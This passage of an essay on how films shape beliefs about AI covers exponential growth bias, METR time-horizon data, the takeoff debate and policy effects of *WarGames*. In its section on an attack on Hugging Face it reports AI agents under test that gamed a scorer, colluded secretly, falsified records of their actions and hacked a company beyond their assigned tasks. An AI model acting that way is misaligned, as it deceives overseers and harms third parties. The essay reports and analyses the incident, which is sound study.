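In 2021 most people had to imagine what it would be like to talk to a capable machine. Several students in the first round of the Budapest interviews said they had only used assistants such as Siri, which they did not count as real AI. By the second round, three years later, many had used ChatGPT or an image generator. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students had often assumed that machines would not be truly creative for the foreseeable future, if ever, but hardly anyone in the second round thought so.

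The two rounds involved different people, so Vicsek and Pinter cannot show that any individual changed their mind. News coverage of AI also changed a great deal between the rounds and may have caused some of the new worries. Even so, people who have used a chatbot seem likely to judge what chatbots do from that experience rather than from a film.

An older study, by Bruckenberger and colleagues in 2013, had a similar result. They found that science fiction had raised people's expectations of robots and may have stirred fears of replacement or subjugation. Pintér reports that when people met a real robot designed for city streets, they adjusted both their hopes and their fears to fit it.

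Familiarity with AI does not always calm people, though. In the experiment on social networks for AI agents, the heaviest users of AI reacted most strongly. Someone who has watched a chatbot write a working program may find it easier to believe that a group of chatbots could organise something. Some of the Budapest students also thought ChatGPT made the films more plausible, because a machine that already talks fluently might go on to do much more.

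Nobody has directly compared how watching films and using AI affect attitudes to AI. Researchers could randomly assign people who have barely used AI to use a chatbot for a month, watch several films about machines, do both or do neither, and then ask all four groups the same questions. Using AI would probably affect beliefs about present systems more than films would. It offers much less guidance on how soon a far more capable system might arrive, so films may still influence beliefs about that.

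## Beliefs about speed and growth

People can misjudge how suddenly a danger will arrive and how large it will become. Films are a likely source of the first error, because a disaster that takes years is hard to make exciting. The second error can occur without the influence of films, because people who rely on intuition tend to underestimate exponential growth, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Both errors matter for AI because some of its measured abilities have grown roughly exponentially for several years.

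### How far films compress time

The table sets the timings in three films against the nearest real record.

| Film | Event | Time in the film | Real record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outbreak* | Infection to death | Under 48 hours | About 8 to 37 days for Ebola |
| *Contagion* | Course of the epidemic | Hundreds of days | 118 days for the median Ebola outbreak, about two and a half years for the West African one |
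| *The Day After* | Flight of Soviet missiles | About 30 minutes | Roughly the same |

The Ebola figure in the first row is the incubation period (2 to 21 days) plus the 6 to 16 days between becoming infectious and dying. Motaba, the virus in *Outbreak*, therefore kills at least four times faster than Ebola.

*Contagion* follows a realistic timeline but skips most of the waiting, so viewers see hundreds of days pass in one evening. Some may remember the dates and others only the film's fast pace, but none of the audience studies described earlier measured this.

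Three films are too few to show how often films shorten the real timing of events, and only one of them clearly does. *The Day After Tomorrow* shortens it far more, with an ice age that arrives in days. Films about machine takeovers are harder to check because there is no recorded takeover to compare them with.

### How growth outruns intuition

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals follows this formula:

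N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

N₀ is the starting amount, t is the time that has passed, and d is the doubling time. Suppose 100 people have a disease and the total doubles every 3 days. In 30 days the total doubles ten times, reaching 100 × 2¹⁰, or 102,400. If the total instead grew by 100 every 3 days, it would reach 1,100.

| Day | Doubling every 3 days | Adding 100 every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
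| 6 | 400 | 300 |
| 15 | 3,200 | 600 |
| 24 | 25,600 | 900 |
| 30 | 102,400 | 1,100 |

After six days the two epidemics differ by only 100 cases, and a health official could easily mistake one for the other. Half of the 102,400 cases appear in the last three days.

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people exponentially growing series, as numbers or as graphs, and asked them to extend the series by intuition. The answers fell far short of the correct values. Explaining exponential growth to participants did not help, and neither did everyday experience with growing quantities.

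In March 2020 Joris Lammers and colleagues looked for the same error in a real epidemic by questioning Americans about the spread of the coronavirus. Participants thought its growth was closer to a straight line than it was, and conservatives did so more than liberals. The political difference suggests that arithmetic was not the only problem. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants had the numbers in front of them, but people may get a real epidemic's numbers wrong because they haven't followed the news or don't trust it.

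People tend to underestimate exponential growth even without the influence of stories, so exponential growth bias is an ordinary error rather than a distortion. People can also overestimate growth by assuming that the doubling time will stay the same. A projection from the early growth of the 2026 Ebola epidemic would have been more than ten times too high by November.

### Why the two errors do not cancel

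A film that makes disasters look too fast could offset a viewer's tendency to underestimate growth enough to produce a correct prediction for a particular day. For example, a viewer might expect the epidemic above to begin as it might in a film, with thousands of people falling ill at once, and then to add the same number of cases every day. If that number is 3,410, the viewer will correctly predict 102,400 cases on day 30.

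The same viewer would expect about 24,000 cases after a week, when there would be about 500, and might reasonably decide that the warnings had been exaggerated. If nothing slowed the epidemic, their estimate for day 60 would be far too low, at about 205,000 cases when the formula gives 105 million.

In the first week, both errors encourage people to wait. The sudden disaster has not happened, and 500 cases do not look likely to become 100,000 soon. But each three-day delay doubles the number of cases that officials face when they act.

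Correcting one error would not correct the other. Someone who learns that epidemics take months may still think a small one will stay small, and learning about doubling may not stop people from expecting the first sign of trouble to be a burning city.

### The same arithmetic for AI

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures their growth with the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a system completes half the time. METR's staff estimate how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks, have an AI system attempt them, and fit a curve to the results:

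chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the system completes a 15-minute task 80% of the time and a four-hour task 20% of the time. These times describe how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

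In a table from January, METR (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, has a horizon of 320 minutes. Rearranging the growth formula gives the doubling time over those 273 days:

d = 273 ÷ log₂(320 ÷ 60) ≈ 113 days

The horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months. Someone who assumes linear growth would add another 260 minutes for the next nine months and forecast 580 minutes, a little under ten hours. Someone who assumes a constant doubling time would multiply the horizon by 5.33 again and forecast about 28 hours, nearly three times as long.

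Two models are too few to establish a trend, so this is only an illustration. METR's own estimates of the doubling time, which use more models, depend heavily on the starting date. They are 196 days for the period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and the fix lowered some by up to 20%. If the correction took the full 20% off Opus 4.5 and nothing off the older model, the straight line would give about seven and a half hours, and constant doubling would give about 18 hours instead of 28. The error compounds because the forecast uses the inflated figure twice, once as the starting point and once to calculate the growth rate.

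One new model is not enough to show which forecast is better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the straight line in the example predicted a horizon of six to seven hours, and constant doubling predicted eight to ten. METR estimated 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI points out that the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Both forecasts fall inside that interval. The longer record is more informative. METR found that constant doubling fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line did.

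### What the time horizon leaves out

In January, METR's researchers had human timings for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. They found that the choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve. When they dropped the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7.

By May the best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so those tasks could not have confirmed or refuted the 28-hour forecast in the example.

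The horizon also applies mainly to software tasks. METR (2026) notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the software tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of humans is small and biased.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. A higher bar affects the length of the time horizons more than their growth, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the panic, had a horizon of around 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%.

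People who work with these figures can still underestimate growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, describes forecasts for 2026 that seemed much too conservative a month after the writer made them. At the 2019 to 2025 growth rate, the best horizon would have risen from about five hours to somewhat under 20 by the end of the year. A forecaster who understands exponential growth still has to choose a doubling time, and the choice between 89 and 196 days makes an enormous difference within a couple of years.

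### Whether the public expects AI to move too fast

A survey from spring 2026 suggests that films have not convinced the public that machines go from helpful to unstoppable overnight. People who believed this might be expected to forecast faster progress than experts do, but the public did not. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports when AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected an AI model to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more.

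| Group | Median date for 8-hour tasks | Median forecast of the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 3.5 hours |
| Experts | 2030 | 3.4 hours |
| Public | 2037 | 3 hours |

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026, so the public did not seem badly misinformed about the present. The groups disagreed about what would happen after that. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's forecast for the end of 2026 and was close to the other two groups' forecasts.

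Exponential growth bias cannot fully explain the public's late date. The public's short-term forecast has the horizon rising from 1.5 hours in April to 3 hours in December. If it kept gaining the same number of hours each month, it would reach eight hours in 2029. The public's median date is eight years later than that, so many respondents must have expected progress to slow down or answered the two questions without connecting them. The experts' date of 2030 is also later than a straight line through their own forecast, which reaches eight hours in 2028.

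Whether 2037 is too late depends on which tasks count. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares METR-style charts with data OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. On real research work at OpenAI, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes, even after Naam adjusted that figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. At Google the figure was about nine minutes.

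Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates are nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's figure for real work. By the benchmark estimates, AI may already have passed the mark that the public expects it to reach in 2037. On the real-work measure, it still needs to improve 30-fold, or about five doublings. It would get there in 2028 if it doubled every four months, or in 2037 if each doubling took a little over two years. Naam thinks real-world growth is much slower than the charts imply, so the public's caution may be justified.

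The institute also asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards count as 7 and electricity as 8. The public's average was 7.25, compared with 8.06 for experts. Only 42% of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. The public therefore expects AI to progress more slowly, matter less and have worse effects than experts do. Gloomy films could have contributed to the pessimism about AI's effects, but they would not obviously lead people to expect slower progress or a less important technology.

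The institute's report has no data on which films people had seen, so it cannot show whether science fiction fans gave earlier dates than other people. The survey also covered when an ability would arrive, not how quickly a disaster would unfold afterwards. Someone could believe that capable machines are a century away but will take over within a day of arriving, so a survey about dates could miss the effect if films do mislead people about speed. Many of the Budapest students put the darkest scenarios 100 or 200 years away, which fits the public's late dates but doesn't show how fast the students imagined the disaster itself.

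### The dispute over takeoff

Yudkowsky thought takeoff could be very fast, because a machine able to improve itself might surpass humans before anyone could respond. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slower, with weaker systems transforming the economy over several years first. Even this slower takeoff would be far faster than earlier technological revolutions.

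The disagreement is about what happens when AI does AI research. Better systems could produce still better ones in less time, shortening the doubling time. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and research may have to wait for computer chips or for experiments that take a fixed amount of time.

Small changes in doubling time have large effects. At one doubling every four months, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, ten take 26 months. If each takes 10% longer, ten take 64 months. If doubling times kept shrinking by 10%, an unlimited number of doublings would in theory fit into 40 months, because 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. Nothing real can grow without limit, so some constraint would have to slow growth before then, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

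METR's records up to March 2025 fitted a constant doubling time better than a hyperbolic curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Newer evidence has revived the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty.

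Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls, and some said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is not the speed of the whole company. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

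Outsiders can't easily check the report, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the removal because he feared giving competitors "a roadmap for others to go faster". His reason may be good, but outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence.

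The report still alarmed several prominent researchers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, now on OpenAI's board and speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster killing very large numbers of people, or the overthrow of a government, in six months. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said that an intelligence explosion, or runaway improvement of AI by AI, now seemed to be coming in 2027. Mother Jones adds that most people who worry about such extreme risks think they are more likely a few years away.

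In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi writes that superintelligence in 2027 is a serious possibility, but he worries that some people now treat it as the expected outcome. He also asks why people needed METR's report to change their minds when the companies had been describing similar acceleration for months.

Two weeks after that report, METR published an update on public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains on some tasks but weaker results where success depends on judgement. AI models also tried to design new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. If humans still have to choose what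 to study, that could slow the feedback loop however quickly AI writes code. But AI models, though poor at this in November 2026, may soon improve.

In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) turned the dispute into a question that events could eventually settle. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that, if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027, AI progress would then become more than three times as fast. Researchers could ask people the same question after randomly assigning them to watch a film about AI or an unrelated one. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether the film changed beliefs about takeoff, even though nobody yet knows the right answer.

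## Beliefs about how AI would cause harm

In the standard film about dangerous AI, a machine becomes conscious, hates people or judges them unfit to live, and attacks them with robots or missiles until a hero stops it. The *Terminator* films follow this plot. Someone who took them as a guide to AI would look out for the wrong things.

### How common the standard plot is

*Position* (2024), a paper criticising unscientific claims about AI's abilities, reports a study by Saffari and colleagues of the 134 highest-rated science fiction films on the Internet Movie Database. Of the 108 robots with AI in the study, 74 (69%) had a human shape, and 68 of those 74 could interact with people at close to a human level. Saffari and colleagues defined a robot as any artificial entity that can sense and act. That definition would include a ship's computer like HAL, so the result is not simply due to leaving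 out machines without bodies.

They also describe a common plot in which people treat machines as inferior, although the machines are self-aware and want to survive. Humanity then faces a stronger and cleverer enemy. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) likewise describes most shows about AI failure as following the *Terminator* pattern, in which a machine becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. These descriptions are not counts, so they support the claim that the plot is common but not any particular percentage.

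Stories about AI express fears other than an uprising. Cave and Dihal, in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, sorted the hopes and fears in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four pairs. The hope of a much longer life goes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of a life without work goes with the fear of becoming redundant. People hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that humans will stop needing one another. The last pair is the hope of using AI to gain power over others and the fear that it will turn against us, and only this pair involves an uprising. The pairs show the range of these stories, but not how many stories fall into each.

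Some of the most famous fictional machines harm people without hating them. The film *2010* (1984), the sequel to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, explains that HAL killed because its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew conflicted with its basic function of reporting information accurately. Colossus imprisons humanity to end war, and VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), has much the same aim.

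Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018) compared the messages of films and television series with the concerns of AI professionals. Twelve messages matched no concern, including two about whether AI systems should count as legal persons. One reason it gave was that human-level AI was still a long way off, a claim researchers now dispute. Its full list of messages separates "AI will be evil" from AI as an "unreasonable optimizer", which pursues its goal in ways most people would find unreasonable. Either message can produce a film about a murderous computer, but only the unreasonable optimizer resembles misalignment.

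### What researchers describe instead

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, or misuse, does not require the AI system to malfunction. Someone asks for help with fraud, propaganda or a cyberattack, and the system provides it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, modelled on a real incident, in which a newspaper writer uses a chatbot to invent a fatal train accident. If a film told that story, the villain would be the writer rather than the chatbot.

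Misalignment is a type of malfunction. A system that tampers with its tests may do little damage, but a more capable one that controls something important could do a great deal, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't wish anyone harm.

Experts disagree about whether AI could end in catastrophe, but they are not arguing about whether machines will hate people. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses AI models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to writing the most complex program ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, expects people to develop countermeasures, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter does. The two men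 mainly disagree about how fast AI's abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

Koçak and colleagues compared pairs of arguments from optimists and pessimists, and found that the two sides contradicted each other in 82% of pairs about existential risk and 37% of pairs about jobs. On both subjects, most of the disagreement concerned causes and forecasts. But AI models did the classifying, and the arguments came from guests on one podcast, who are not a representative sample of experts.

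Human influence could also shrink without any system malfunctioning. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. A government that depends on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. If most of its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would have more reason to please those companies. Firms that kept people in charge might also lose business to firms that handed decisions to AI, so each handover could seem sensible to the people making it.

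This is an argument about incentives, and no country has yet gone through the process. Oil states are a rough comparison. Some governments funded by oil largely ignore their citizens, but Norway has remained a democracy, so the outcome is not inevitable. People might also use AI to notice the problem and defend their interests. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by the time people tried to reverse the change, they would have lost much of the power needed to do so.

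A film about people gradually losing influence to AI would be slow, because the process has no villain and doesn't happen on a particular day. E. M. Forster came close to depicting it in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and rely on a machine for everything. *WALL-E* shows a gentler version of this dependence.

The table compares the four parts of the standard plot with what researchers describe, and gives a film that departs from each.

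| Part of the plot | What researchers describe | An exception on screen |
|---|---|---|
| The machine becomes conscious | Harm does not require consciousness | *WarGames*: the computer mistakes a game for a war |
| It hates or judges people | People misuse it, or it pursues the wrong goal | *2001* and *2010*: HAL has conflicting orders |
| It uses robots or missiles | Fraud, hacking, bad decisions or growing dependence | *Her*: virtual assistants form intimate relationships with many people |
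| A hero stops it | Companies and governments have to prevent or contain the harm | *Colossus*: the machine wins |

Viewers may be especially likely to apply fiction's idea of a sentient machine to the chatbots they use. TechRadar's *Science fiction sold us “good” AI* quotes Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies AI and religion. She thinks people who talk to a chatbot feel they are meeting one of the sentient beings of science fiction. She adds that developers have based some chatbot personas on those stories and even trained them on the stories. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, and a machine that chats fluently about its feelings might seem conscious even to someone who had never seen a film about one.

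Users' expectations can also change how a chatbot behaves. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative started a hostile feedback loop, and the chatbot then behaved as they expected. If people get such expectations from films, films could help produce the behaviour they depict.

### What people say could go wrong

In August 2025 Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans about generative AI, which produces text, images and the like. They first asked what people thought of its abilities and impact, then gave each person one of 24 scenarios, most of them about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Some people read only the start of a scenario, such as a request to Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and said what could go wrong. Others also read about a failure, such as a recipe that contains nuts, and judged how likely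 it was.

When Li and colleagues asked what could go wrong with AI, people mostly named faults they could see for themselves. Of the answers, 28% described poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% described hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). When people explained their opinions of AI's impact, 43% of answers were entirely positive, while others named harms such as job losses (12.8%), environmental damage (11.6%) and a loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). An AI uprising was not a common answer.

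These worries have little in common with *The Terminator*, though fears about lost jobs and weaker thinking resemble the fear of redundancy that Cave and Dihal identified and recall the idle passengers in *WALL-E*. People can worry about their jobs without a film to prompt them, so the resemblance is not evidence that films had any effect.

An older study had a very different result. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) describes interviews with 22 people who had attended a match of the board game Go between a human and a computer. Asked about the term "AI", most of them talked about watching science fiction films, naming Skynet, HAL and the machines in *The Matrix*. Perhaps people in 2017 knew AI only from films, while people in 2025 had used chatbots, as the Budapest interviews also suggest. But "AI" is also a broader term than "generative AI",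 and a contest between a human and a machine is an obvious reminder of films about such contests.

The 2025 survey was also poorly suited to detecting fear of machine takeover. Someone imagining a chatbot that helps with a recipe has little reason to mention the end of humanity. In addition, 93% of the participants used generative AI, and 85% reported using ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Li and colleagues had advertised the study as being about generative AI, which probably attracted people already interested in it.

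Answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. In 2020, Nader and colleagues found some belief in an AI takeover, but they asked about it directly. An open question such as "What could go wrong?" shows what comes to mind first. People may accept that a takeover is possible and still think first of AI giving wrong answers, because they have seen that happen recently.

Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, although it is common in reported incidents. This may be because most of the scenarios asked people to imagine themselves as the user, which Li and colleagues concede could have discouraged them from thinking of users as a source of harm. When the researchers described failures to them, participants tended to find those that came from how people use AI more likely than other kinds. People may therefore recognise misuse when they read about it, even if they don't think of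 it unprompted.

People's answers depended more on the setting than on the mechanism of harm. Two scenarios involved the same failure, a lapse in common sense, but people worried about false beliefs spreading when a chatbot said that no African country has a name beginning with K, and about injury when it recommended a recipe with nuts. They tended to name the same risks whether or not they had read about the failure itself.

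Few participants mentioned causes they could not see in a chatbot's answers, such as how companies collect data. Li and colleagues think users are more aware of failures they experience directly. If so, these omissions reflect ordinary gaps in knowledge rather than distortions caused by films.

When asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 49% of participants named governments or regulators and 47% named AI companies, rather than a hero.

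### Whether fiction helps or misleads

Vicsek and Pinter are among those who worry that films make a serious danger look silly. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, contains a possible example. Almost all the experts interviewed thought superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) belonged more to fiction than to reality.

But most of these experts also had a technical reason, that existing AI was "narrow" and far from superintelligence, so they might have said the same if there had been no films about AI catastrophe. Researchers could test whether films make the danger easier to dismiss by giving people an argument for taking the risk seriously and adding a comparison to *The Terminator* for half of them. If the comparison made the argument less convincing, that would be good evidence that films have this effect.

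Other critics think fiction has made people take the danger too seriously. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the idea of AI as an existential risk to fiction and argues that reading fiction literally is damaging the world. She contrasts the AI industry's worldview with the climate catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues describe a related view among advocates of responsible AI development, who think talk of extinction diverts attention from nearer and more serious risks, such as lost jobs and misinformation.

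An idea that began in fiction can still be true. Novelists wrote about trips to the Moon long before engineers made them possible. Influence also ran from AI scientists to filmmakers. Heffernan describes Stanley Kubrick, the director of *2001*, as having been seduced by a story that AI scientists told. A resemblance between a film and a researcher's fear is weak evidence for or against the fear, because either may have influenced the other.

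Li and colleagues' participants readily named present harms from AI, so decades of such films have not stopped people from noticing them. People might still have paid more attention to these harms without the films. An experiment discussed below tested whether news about AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms.

Fiction's defenders think it is right about the main point, that a capable system may pursue a goal against its makers' wishes. The mathematician Norbert Wiener used stories to explain this danger in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In one, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death in a factory. Wiener warned that machines would carry out instructions just as literally.

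"The Monkey's Paw" shows far more clearly than *The Terminator* that something can be dangerous without being hostile. Someone who learns from a film that dangerous machines are hostile may decide that a polite and helpful chatbot must be safe. They would have learned that machines can be dangerous but become worse at recognising which ones are.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what the agents were trying to do. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

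The agents were taking a test of hacking ability. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with these tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack, which began on 11 July, three days after the first message on the agents' main message board.

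To get a passing score, the agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal an answer key. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place the check they expected, so the simpler cheat would have worked.

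Much of this could be the plot of a film. AI agents communicated in secret, and one of them assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. They researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained falsified parts, all on a small scale. Agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. When one agent discovered the message board, it wrote "We've found other agents!" with what reads like delight.

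The agents' excited language is poor evidence that they had become conscious. AI models learn from human writing, including science fiction, and can produce such language whether or not they feel anything. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and its findings about their motives do not depend on whether they were conscious.

The attack differs from the standard plot most in its motive. METR traced it to an attempt to beat a test, and its main findings show no sign that the agents hated people or wanted to rule them. The agents attacked a company's computers, without robots or missiles. They were also wrong about the scorer, which makes them less formidable than Skynet, since Skynet rarely misunderstands its situation. No hero defeated them, and activity fell after many of their runs ended on 12 July. METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

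Misalignment fits the incident better than misuse does, since nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. But people made several of the mistakes that led to it, such as setting impossible tasks and failing to keep the agents apart. A film about the incident would need to spend much of its time on a faulty test, which may make it hard to finance.

The incident strengthens the defence of fiction on its central point, because capable systems did pursue a goal in a way their makers had not authorised, and they knew that they were exceeding their task. It gives much less support to the rest of the film plot. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that advanced AI systems would seriously defy their makers, and a 1% chance that they would do so out of hatred. If the incident is four times as likely in a world where such defiance is coming as in one where it is not, the first figure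 should rise to about 31% and the second to about 3%. METR's finding about motive is a reason to put the second figure lower still.

The incident also gives people less reason to dismiss a danger because it sounds like a film, since hundreds of machines plotting together sounded like one and still happened. The incident does not show that films led anyone to ignore the danger beforehand, because OpenAI's staff could have underestimated the agents for ordinary technical reasons.

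Misaligned agents have now harmed a real company, which complicates the argument about distraction, because that argument relies on a contrast between speculative future dangers and real present ones. Some of what critics called speculation is now a present harm. Human extinction is not, and Heffernan could reasonably object that hacking a company is a very long way from destroying humanity.

People close to the incident still disagree about how alarming it is. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A reader replied that the system might simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, using secrecy and cooperation because they helped. That motive is less sinister than the usual one in films, but it is not obviously safer, because an agent that will attack another company to pass a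 test could do so again whenever a task is hard enough.

METR's account has limits. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and METR says those agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes.

Knowing the agents' goal also doesn't explain why they went so far to reach it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the behaviour came from particular training runs that rewarded it, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. If training rewarded agents for passing tests by any available means, stronger barriers around the next test would not remove that tendency.

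## Films and novels in government decisions

A film can affect policy without changing public opinion if the right official watches it. Accounts of this usually say that a president saw a film and that the government acted some time later. It is hard to determine what the government would have done if the president had not seen the film.

### *WarGames* and the 1984 directive

The best-documented case is Ronald Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer over a telephone line and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had known the Reagans since childhood, when they came to his parents' dinner parties. He recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan* that he arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office. The Reagans watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983,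 the day after its release.

Four days later, at a White House meeting, Reagan described the plot at length and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, 15 months after he asked the question, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computers.

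The main source for this sequence is the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), who describes it in a newspaper article and in his book *Dark Territory*. Several other publications repeat his account but add little independent support, and some make it more dramatic. In Kaplan's account Reagan asked a question, but in the Modern War Institute's summary of a talk by Kaplan, he "ordered" his advisers to look into the threat. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) adds that the film "freaked him out". Some independent support comes from Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was at the screening. He remembers Nancy Reagan asking that evening whether it could really happen, and says the president later raised the film with members of Congress.

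The government had been working on the problem for years before the film. A historian's post, *Computer Security History & the US Government*, describes a September 1976 memorandum in which President Ford ordered further action to protect American telecommunications. MIT Technology Review (2016) reports Kaplan's finding that the government had monitored weaknesses in its own computers and other countries' for decades. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who answered Reagan's question, had been an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA). According to Kaplan, Latham knew the NSA had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that those countries could one day do the same to the United States.

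The government's experts learned nothing new from the film, but it prompted the president to question them. Kaplan describes the memos, working groups and meetings that led from his question to the directive, which are much better evidence than an aide's memory of the president's mood. Without the film, the United States would probably have adopted a similar policy eventually, because its agencies were buying computers quickly and foreign spies were already breaking into them, though perhaps later and without a president's attention.

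The film had less influence on what the directive contained. Latham drafted it and put the NSA in charge of computer security across the government and beyond, which reflects his career more than anything in the plot. Congress later passed a law overriding that part because the Texas congressman Jack Brooks objected to giving a spy agency such a role at home. *NSDD 145* gives initial priority to computers connected to telecommunications systems. That matches the teenager's use of a phone line in *WarGames*, but it also matches Ford's concerns in 1976.

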